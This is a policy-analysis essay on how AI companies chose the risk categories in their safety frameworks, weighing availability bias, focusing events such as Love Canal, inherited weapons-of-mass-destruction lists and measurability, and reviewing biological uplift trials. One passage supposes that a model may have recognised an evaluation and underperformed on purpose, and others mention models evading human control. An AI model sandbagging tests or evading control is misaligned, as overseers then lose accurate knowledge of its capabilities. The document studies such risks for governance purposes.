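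Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 a chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste in an abandoned canal there, and houses and a school later went up around it. The canal overflowed in 1976. Early in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency found low levels of toxic chemicals and did not consider them threatening, but newspapers were already carrying frightening stories. A resident, Lois Gibbs, went door to door organising protests and eventually appeared on national television. The state's health commissioner declared an emergency that August.

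In 1980 someone leaked a study that had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, and President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Scientists later discredited the study. A panel of experts appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its conclusions had no noticeable influence on what followed. Anyone who questioned the alarming data risked being accused of joining a cover-up. Also in 1980, Congress passed the Superfund law, which committed $1.6 billion over five years to cleaning up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein say it remains unproven that the contamination ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

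They picked a case that suits their argument, and they "plead guilty" to exploiting their readers' reliance on the availability heuristic. They also grant that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to problems that people have ignored for years. But the Environmental Protection Agency was already working on an ambitious law about contaminated sites before the news coverage of 1978, although it was Love Canal that got the law through Congress.

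Kuran and Sunstein note that a cascade can stay within a small group. Few people write safety frameworks, so a belief could spread among them in this way. Reputation might also matter, since a company that quietly stopped testing for biological weapons would face awkward questions even if its own specialists privately thought the risk overrated.

Political scientists have a related idea, the focusing event. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia review, describes it as a sudden, rare and harmful event that can reveal a danger, mobilise people to fix the policy that allowed it, and briefly make change possible. Birkland's *After Disaster* gives the example of the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Legislation on oil spills had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years. The spill's damage was highly visible, the public was outraged, and Congress passed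 the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

Not every disaster has this effect. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Birkland attributes this to the accident's intangible damage and to a debate that was already highly polarised. Kurtz (2004), in *Coastal Oil Pollution*, doubts that the spill alone explains even the oil law, because crises act alongside other short-term and long-term influences that can help or hinder change.

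At Love Canal and in Alaska, disasters revived existing proposals. If the same happened inside AI companies, an event could have determined when a category entered a framework, while its content came from earlier threat modelling. Both explanations would then be partly true.

The oil law also outlasted the public's attention. E&E News' *30 years later, Exxon Valdez's legacy still gushes* describes how thousands of tankers changed from single to double hulls over the following 25 years. A homeowner has to renew a flood policy every year, but a law stays in force until somebody repeals it. A risk category is more like the law, so a company that lost interest in a danger would probably cut the testing long before it deleted the category.

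### Disasters with no precedent

If people judge danger by the examples they can recall, they will probably underrate unprecedented disasters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes this argument in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), a survey of psychological research. He starts from a study of flood plains by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought worth worrying about. Dams and levees can make this worse. They stop the small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood then does so much damage that average yearly losses rise.

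Yudkowsky extends this to human extinction, which people may underrate because it has never happened. A volcanic eruption more than 70,000 years ago may have nearly caused it, but that was long before writing, so no account of it survives.

He also thinks people learn lessons that are too specific. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American regulators banned box-cutters from aeroplanes, but he complains that they did not learn the wider lesson that unprecedented disasters happen and that it is worth preparing for the unexpected. By the same reasoning, an AI company might be more worried about pandemics after living through one, but no more curious about what else it had failed to imagine.

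Experience may never correct the mistake. Societies can learn from failures such as overfishing and organise to stop them, but the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) that rare catastrophic risks are a different type of problem, which people both misperceive and mismanage. He blames political forces as well as psychology, so even a company that judged a rare danger correctly might do little about it. One likely reason, which Yudkowsky quotes from the writer Nassim Taleb, is that the cost of prevention is easy to add up, but it is hard to tell whether the precaution worked or the disaster was never coming.

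Several of the lists include automated AI research or loss of control, which have no precedent, and this counts against the view that vivid events chose the categories. A defender might reply that films and novels have made rogue machines easy to picture. Tversky and Kahneman similarly remarked that a vivid film about an accidental nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely. But there are films about almost every danger, so if fiction counts as a vivid event, no list could be evidence against the theory. It is better to concede that past disasters don't explain these categories.

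### Whether specialists are immune

Most of this evidence comes from students, homeowners and voters. The people who choose risk categories at AI companies know more, work in teams and can take months to decide.

People who know more still make similar errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. They picked the more common of two causes of death 77% of the time, compared with 71% for students, and their errors followed almost the same pattern. Tversky and Kahneman cite an earlier study of six editors of a student publication, who wrongly thought that words in their own writing began with "re" more often than they ended with it. Neither group consisted of experts on risk.

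Professional forecasters are a closer comparison. Yudkowsky describes an experiment at a forecasting congress in which one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, yet the analysts who considered it gave significantly higher probabilities. The added detail presumably made the story easier to believe. This error is worrying for anyone who judges threats by reading detailed scenarios, though it is different from the availability heuristic.

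Other evidence suggests that specialists are less swayed by vivid events. When Slovic's group had experts and laypeople rate thirty activities and technologies, the experts rated nuclear power as much less risky than the laypeople did, and X-rays and swimming as more risky. The experts' ratings followed the estimated number of deaths fairly closely. At Love Canal, the expert panel also resisted the panic, but the politicians who made the decisions paid the panel little attention.

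However, the experts who rated X-rays and swimming could draw on records of deaths or at least on technical estimates. Nobody has comparable figures for AI-assisted weapons. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the biases they found might be even stronger where good data are lacking, and cited genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example.

Structured methods probably help. The same researchers cite evidence that people estimate better after breaking a question into parts, and that asking them for specific examples first can partly reduce the bias. A good threat model does something like both. But these methods can't help with a harm that nobody thought to consider.

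None of these studies tested a team of specialists choosing which catastrophes to work on, and none measured availability bias in the choice of AI risk categories. Applying them to AI companies is an inference from how other people behave, but a reasonable one, because the companies have to choose among many dangers with little evidence. Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What?* that nobody can take precautions against everything, since precautions create risks of their own, and that the availability heuristic often determines which risks get attention. The companies' procedures may still filter out most of the bias, and psychology alone can't show whether they do.

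### How a list shaped by events would change over time

If vivid events drive the choice, companies should add a category, or sharply increase testing in an existing one, within a year or two of a disaster that resembles it. This should happen even if the disaster provided no evidence about what AI models can do, so COVID-19 is again a better test than the AI incidents of 2026.

Interest should then decline even if no one has found that the danger is smaller. The frameworks are too new to show this clearly. If attention to pandemics followed the same course as flood insurance, which is a big assumption, the effect of COVID-19 would last until about the end of the decade. The decline should appear first in budgets and in the number of new tests. Outsiders would need to know why a company cut its biological testing, because a cut made in response to better safeguards would not count as an example.

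If vivid events chose the categories, the lists would also lack serious harms that have never happened, and companies would measure severity by the worst event that people remember. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons does refer to COVID-19, but as a minimum severity, whereas Kates's managers treated the last flood as a maximum. To support the prediction about missing harms, a critic would have to name an unprecedented danger that meets the companies' own criteria but is missing from their lists.

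## The view that governments and ease of measurement chose the categories

When AI companies wrote the first safety frameworks, governments had kept a list of the most feared weapons since 1948. On a third view, the companies took over that list, along with some newer worries of national security officials, and then kept the items they knew how to test. This could have happened even if nobody at a company had modelled a threat carefully or thought much about the pandemic.

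### A list from 1948

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United Nations General Assembly passed its first resolution. It set up a commission to work towards eliminating atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", but did not specify those other weapons. Another UN commission, responsible for conventional arms, needed to know which weapons fell outside its remit. TIME's *Armaments* reported that the American adviser Franklin Lindsay suggested the term should cover any invention that could do as much damage as a natural disaster or an epidemic.

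Lindsay's definition depended only on the amount of damage, so a cyberattack or an AI system could in principle have qualified. In August 1948 the commission instead named particular weapons, partly as a way to divide work between two committees. Its list was atomic explosives, radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with a comparable destructive effect. Governments have debated that last clause for decades without agreeing to add anything to the four named types. Armed forces eventually called these four types CBRN, the class that appears in many AI frameworks.

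The US Congress adopted the same types for a different purpose in 1994, when it made using a weapon of mass destruction a federal crime. The statute, *18 U.S.C. § 2332a* (reproduced by FindLaw), covers poisonous chemicals, biological agents and toxins, and weapons designed to release dangerous radiation. It also covers ordinary bombs, so the legal category is a poor guide to how many people a weapon can kill. Prosecutors used the statute against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber after two pressure-cooker bombs killed three people in 2013.

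National security agencies had also organised themselves around this class of weapons, whereas none had spent decades preparing for AI systems that escape their operators. By 2023 the Department of Homeland Security had an office for countering weapons of mass destruction, and President Biden asked the department to study how AI might help people make CBRN weapons.

### Official requests in 2023 and 2024

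On July 21, 2023, two months before Anthropic published its first framework, seven AI companies made voluntary promises to the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to test their models with significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks and to cyber capabilities. They also agreed to examine how models use tools and control physical systems, whether models can copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias.

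Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appeared before a Senate subcommittee. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he warned of large-scale misuse in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry "and especially biology". He wanted tests for the misuse of biology, cyber systems and radiological materials to have top priority, because he considered these threats imminent and severe. He also thought it natural for governments to lead where they had specialised expertise. The Star reported the senators' reaction under the headline *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

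Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), signed on October 30, gives three examples of what makes a powerful model a serious security risk. The model might make CBRN weapons much easier for non-experts to obtain, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human control through deception. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, later reused these examples almost word for word in a report on openly released models.

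That same week, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. In their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 nations were ready to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the example of AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons. Ministers also reaffirmed the existing treaties on those weapons. The sixteen companies that promised frameworks at Seoul could choose their own categories, but they mostly chose ones that governments had already named.

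Some of the companies' work on these risks came before their commitments to governments, which suggests that they were not simply doing as they were told. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written before a summit in Paris in February 2025, presents the company's Preparedness Framework as part of its progress on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments, but OpenAI had published that framework five months before Seoul. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the promises to the White House, OpenAI had also asked outside specialists to check whether the model would help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. By the time Amodei testified, Anthropic had briefed government officials on its own study of biological misuse.

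Companies and governments evidently influenced each other. Both probably based their categories on the same older class of weapons and consulted some of the same specialists. Governments may have had more influence later, since a company that left biology out of its framework in 2024 would have had to explain why.

Inheritance also can't explain what the companies left out. They had promised to test for societal risks such as bias, and the governments at Bletchley had named disinformation. Yet none of the seven companies compared earlier has a category for bias, and only Google DeepMind has one for manipulation. The companies also preferred the national security list to other official schemes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) mentions an American scheme that describes the characteristics of trustworthy systems without prescribing types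 of risk, and a Chinese one that includes "cognitive" and ethical risks.

### Definitions in law

Legislators have since written versions of this list into law. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, refers to risks identified by "international approaches" and repeats much of the July 2023 White House list in nearly the same words, including models that copy themselves. The code of practice under the Act has a shorter list of four systemic risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code must always assess these four and also look for others.

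California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A bank run set off by a model's bad advice could do far more than $1 billion of damage and still fall outside the definition.

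New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had a slightly different rule. It covered harm involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The cause had to be a CBRN weapon or a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

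Federal policy has narrowed instead. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. His own order of June 2, 2026 asks companies to let the government examine certain models before release, and agencies choose those models solely by their cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and describes an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. Some members of Congress want to go further, and the Research Service mentions a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before release and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that covers security testing of frontier models.

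| Official list | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Control of AI systems | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biological, chemical, radiological | Yes | Self-replication | Tool use; societal risks |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Evasion of human control | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Biotechnology | Yes | Unintended issues of control | Disinformation |
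| EU code of practice, July 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Evasion of control | Serious crimes by unsupervised models |
| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | None | Yes | None | None |

The law has clearly shaped some company documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote with regulators in mind, uses the same four risk categories as the EU code. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California that covers CBRN threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control.

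But neither company included the whole list in its own framework. Anthropic's even lacks a specific threshold for cyberattacks, the only item that appears in every row of the table. For these two companies at least, the law explains what they report to regulators better than what they prioritise.

### Borrowing between competitors

Companies also take ideas from one another. OpenAI, for example, based its selection criteria partly on Meta's framework. Officials encouraged this through the July 2023 commitments, in which the companies agreed to establish or join a forum for developing and adopting shared safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum the same month. Two years later, the Forum reported an emerging consensus around CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Every member's framework covered at least two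 of the three.

The Forum's reasons why these risks suit a framework partly support the inheritance view. The Forum notes that governments in different jurisdictions generally acknowledge these risks and that international laws and norms already cover some of them, whereas culture may influence how people see other AI risks. A company with customers in many countries will find it easier to defend a test for help with making nerve gas than a test for political manipulation, because nearly every government has already banned nerve gas.

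Researchers can make such a consensus look stronger without adding any evidence. Chin analysed six catastrophic risks, and chose three of them (CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control) because AI companies typically base their assessments on those three. Chin says this openly, and remarks that the wider literature's categorisation of such risks seems "fairly subjective". But anyone who cited Chin's paper as independent support for the companies' choice would be counting the companies' opinion twice.

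Companies could arrive at similar lists by reasoning well about the same facts, so shared mistakes would be better evidence that the lists have a common source. The nearest thing to a shared mistake is the CBRN class, which four of the seven companies compared earlier use. Someone who started from what a language model can do would have little reason to group an infectious disease with a radioactive source, which can't spread from person to person.

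That is good evidence that labs inherited the weapons categories. The case is weaker for cyberattacks, which were never part of the 1948 class, though governments had named them before the first frameworks appeared. It is weakest for automated AI research, which isn't a separate item on any of the official lists in the table.

### Why some risks get tests sooner

Governments may have supplied most of the candidate categories, and ease of testing may have determined which ones companies kept. To build a test, a company needs specialists who can write the questions, answers that other specialists will accept as right or wrong, and an outcome that everybody recognises as harmful. Biology meets all three requirements. Experienced researchers know which steps of a laboratory procedure beginners get wrong, they can usually agree on whether advice about a step would work, and nobody disputes that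 an epidemic is harmful.

Once somebody has built a test, others can reuse it. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public test from 2024, has several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Despite its name, it has no section on nuclear weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and it includes cybersecurity, which the UN definition of weapons of mass destruction does not. A company can run such a test quickly and compare the score with last year's, but if it is worried about a risk that has no test, it may have to pay for a long research project before it has anything to report.

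*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) discusses two risks that show the difference. The memo draws on a meeting where experts from government, industry, academia and civil society considered how to sort AI systems by expected harm. It suggests that numerical estimates may work for cyberattacks, because security specialists have long-established methods and organisations already report many incidents, which gives a baseline for measuring what AI adds. Minor attacks are also likely to come before major ones, since attackers will be able to break into weak systems before strong ones, and each attack provides more data.

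Damage to the information environment, by contrast, seems to them "inherently qualitative". If large numbers of AI-written articles left a country's voters less able to agree on basic facts, researchers would struggle to say when the damage began, how much of it AI caused, or what test score would have predicted it. Even if this harm were as serious as a large cyberattack, a company could write a threshold for the cyberattack much sooner.

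Caputo and colleagues want risk managers to consider even harms that are hard to quantify. They suggest describing a few representative scenarios, with the full scenario as the highest tier of risk and partial signs of it as lower tiers. A determined company could therefore get around the difficulty of measurement, though its threshold would be vaguer. Caputo and colleagues also explain that companies might not bother, because tests of a model's abilities are relatively simple to run and don't require the company to estimate how likely a harm is or how bad it would be.

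Practicality was part of the discussion from the beginning. Amodei told the senators that long-term risks, such as AI systems beyond human control, were too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach easily. He suggested working on more imminent risks first, as practice. OpenAI later made measurability one of its five criteria, and Anthropic tests automated research only in AI, partly because that field is easier to assess.

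Two facts limit how much the measurement effect can explain. First, companies added autonomous AI behaviour to their frameworks even though, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, there are no established methods for assessing it. A missing test can therefore delay a category without keeping it out. Second, concern about a risk can come before the tests for it. Anthropic spent six months with biosecurity experts studying what its models could contribute to biological misuse because it was already worried. OpenAI described its tracked categories in 2025 as having mature evaluations, but that maturity resulted partly from choices companies had made two years earlier.

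### Older disasters behind the official list

Someone who believes that vivid events determined the categories could accept all of this and argue that the companies inherited fears from older events. The UN commission wrote its definition three years after Hiroshima and used the atomic bomb as its standard of destruction. In March 1995 the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The following year Congress passed the Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, which paid for training emergency workers in American cities. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. Congress then tightened controls on dangerous pathogens, and spending on biodefence rose steeply. A company that adopts the CBRN class might therefore be reacting indirectly to these events.

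This argument is persuasive about Hiroshima, without which the UN would probably have had no such class to define. It doesn't fit the dates of the later attacks, because the UN definition already included chemical and biological weapons in 1948, and American criminal law included them the year before the Tokyo attack. The Tokyo attack and the anthrax letters changed how much money and effort governments put into these existing categories.

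Governments also had decades of expert analysis of these weapons, some of it based on the same disasters. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet the sarin it used in Tokyo was impure, and its attempts to spread anthrax killed nobody. Analysts took this as evidence that practical laboratory skill can be harder to acquire than information. This matters for tests of uplift, because a model that supplies information may not supply the skill. A company that adopts the category can use this analysis, which it would not have for a newly identified danger.

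Expert analysis has been less successful at removing weak items from the list. Specialists generally expect a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, to cause more fear and disruption than deaths. Yet both the EU code and California's law include radiological weapons, and removing them would require formal amendment. OpenAI and Anthropic could simply rewrite their own policies, and neither now has a threshold for radiological weapons in its main framework.

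### How an inherited list would change

If governments and available tests determined the categories, different companies should have similar lists, including any odd groupings, and a new company should start from the established categories. The twelve policies that METR compared mostly fit this pattern.

If this view is right, companies should change their categories after new laws and new tests appear, whether or not there has been a disaster. OpenAI's document for regulators fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence because the company wrote it for that purpose. It would be more convincing if a company added a category to its main framework soon after researchers found a good way to measure the risk, in a year when nothing similar was in the news. Trump's order provides another test, because companies that respond mainly to Washington should now put more effort into cyber and less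 into CBRN. An increase in cyber testing alone would prove little, since companies also had reason to do more of it after the incidents of 2026.

If governments chose the categories, we would expect them to be removed slowly, because legislators seldom reopen a definition and an official gains little by declaring that a feared weapon no longer matters. Most of the laws do still list the four types of weapon named in 1948 together. Companies have moved faster. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and nuclear weapons only sixteen months after publishing its first framework, though it included both again in the document it wrote for regulators.

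## Biological weapons and the influence of COVID-19

Of the categories on the companies' lists, biological weapons are the most likely to have been included because of a recent disaster. Governments have reported more than seven million deaths from COVID-19 to the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO declared the global emergency over in May 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework four months later. All seven of the companies compared earlier list biological weapons. The timing fits the view that vivid events influenced which categories companies chose, but people feared engineered disease long before the pandemic.

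### Concern about engineered disease before 2020

The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran a huge weapons programme. In the decade after the anthrax letters of 2001, concern spread to legitimate research. In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which react to influenza much as people do. The researchers hoped to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic, while critics feared an accident or the publication of instructions for making the virus. The US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017.

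A smaller group was thinking about human extinction. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes in Oxford, participants gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that an engineered pandemic would wipe out humanity by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one. Since they thought an engineered pandemic was forty times more likely to cause extinction, they can't simply have been extrapolating from natural outbreaks.

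In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies pandemics and biological attacks, and $30 million to OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the foundation's technical advisers. So years before COVID-19, at least one person who would help choose risk categories was close to people who took engineered disease very seriously.

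Early in the pandemic, AI researchers still saw little connection between biology and their own systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report with authors from OpenAI and several universities, had grouped the dangers into digital, physical and political security. When OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, its examples of misuse included misinformation, spam and phishing. COVID-19 was a vivid threat that spring, but GPT-3 was too weak to be of much use to a biologist.

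The tests began with stronger models, first GPT-4 at OpenAI and soon afterwards Anthropic's models. In June 2023, researchers at MIT described a classroom exercise in which students questioned chatbots about dangerous pathogens. The chatbots gave relevant information, but the exercise produced no controlled estimate of uplift, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares similar studies. When Anthropic announced its framework in September, its example of deliberate misuse was terrorists or governments creating biological weapons.

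AI companies started evaluating biological risks about three years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, roughly when models became good enough to be worth testing. This timing is only weak evidence that threat modelling, rather than the pandemic, led them to do so, because no company had a safety framework in 2020 to which it could have added biological risks.

### The pandemic as a yardstick

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) limits the current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to those that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". This is the most direct textual link between the pandemic and any company's framework.

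However, Anthropic had listed biological weapons well before it wrote this comparison. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation and gave the example of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covers CBRN weapons without comparing them to any past event. By February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covered weapons whose damage could go "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May, and damage on the scale of COVID-19 is now enough to meet it.

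Anthropic needed a way to say how bad a weapon would have to be, and it used COVID-19, a disaster that every reader remembers, as the measure of severity. This comparison doesn't show that the pandemic led Anthropic to list biology in the first place. Anthropic's earlier silence about the pandemic doesn't rule that out either, because people can have a disaster in mind without writing it down. In version 2.2, Anthropic says it chose its priorities using commissioned research, experts, forecasters, public research, conversations with other companies and internal discussions.

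The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) quotes the biological thresholds of six companies as of May 2025, and none of the quoted passages mentions COVID-19. Google DeepMind refers to a "mass casualty event". OpenAI's example of a highly dangerous new threat is one comparable to a "Class A" agent on the list kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. The CDC published that list in 2000 to prepare for bioterrorism. It includes anthrax and smallpox but no coronavirus, so OpenAI's wording is evidence that the company took its standard from government.

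The measure of harm can still affect which weapons count. A new weapon that could kill 100,000 people would kill far fewer than COVID-19 did. Anthropic's other threshold for chemical and biological weapons wouldn't clearly cover it, because that threshold concerns known weapons and people with basic training. The same weapon would easily have qualified if Anthropic had kept the measure from its 2023 definition, "thousands of deaths".

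### Trials of uplift on paper

The threat-modelling case for listing biology among the risks to evaluate depends heavily on uplift, meaning how much models help people make biological weapons. If models don't help, a company has little reason to test for this risk, however terrible pandemics are.

The first controlled trials came out in January 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks. In a study for RAND, an American policy research institute, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams pose as attackers and plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The chatbots sometimes refused to help, so the study partly measured the companies' safeguards.

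OpenAI avoided this problem in its trial by giving biologists a version of GPT-4 that would answer. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to a model. Access raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* records another null result from Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts.

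In early trials this small, "no significant difference" means only that chance could explain the gap between the groups, so the trials could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They also measured written answers and plans, and a person with a good plan may be unable to carry it out.

### Trials with novices in a laboratory

Researchers then began running laboratory trials, at first with very few people. Anthropic ran a trial with eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make common bacteria produce a particular peptide. The five with AI tended to do better than the five without, but the sample was too small to support a conclusion.

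The largest public trial took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions. Their five tasks were proxies for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus involved was harmless.

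Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they devised after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with AI found it less helpful by the end than in the second week.

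Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result can't exclude a moderate effect. The trial does make it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists. The models' test scores might have led people to expect that they would. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

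Novices gain much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of 57 people, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, which makes the effect sound a little larger than it was. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a factor of three and a half, which is still a big and statistically robust improvement.

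One explanation for the gap between results on screen and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only through hands-on practice. If that were the only cause, better chatbots would make little difference, but *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had also given bad advice. It examined how participants chose materials for one of the tasks, a step they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 completed the task. Participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on work was therefore perhaps 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

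The same reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 result is already a poor guide to current models, and a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes a small study in which novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Some used an early version of the company's Beam model and others used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection concluded that neither offered material uplift, but acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant and included a notable outlier. Comparing two models helps judge the marginal risk of releasing one of them, but it can't show how much better either group did than people with no model.

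*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against comparing these studies' estimates directly, because some come from written tests and others from laboratory work. It also expects uplift to vary with the user. A lone novice may gain information but still be unable to carry out the work, whereas an organised group can pool skills and equipment. All the laboratory trials described here used novices, so they give little evidence about the people who would need the least help.

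### Stronger safeguards on uncertain evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI did it with its ChatGPT agent in July.

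The figures behind such decisions are uncertain. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* gives an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives 1.82 times for the same model and 1.97 times for its successor, Opus 4.5, just under the limit of 2 that Anthropic set in advance. The two figures for Opus 4 probably come from different trials, since the lower one is from a test of protocols with experts. Testers judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. This might have been a real decline, or the model might have recognised the test and underperformed.

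Since then, evidence of AI models' biological capabilities has grown. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-funded attackers. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a practical virology test, compared with an expert average of 0.221. The model also passed the company's benchmark on both long virology tasks. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.1 may be able to help people with basic training make known biological weapons.

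A company that strengthens its safeguards when tests cannot rule out a danger is requiring proof that its model is safe. This is reasonable for irreversible harm, and the Frontier Model Forum's argument for testing before release rests on the same idea. But it means that stronger safeguards are not in themselves evidence of a large danger. As models get better at biology, tests will eventually fail to rule out that they could help novices make biological weapons, whether or not anyone is planning an attack.

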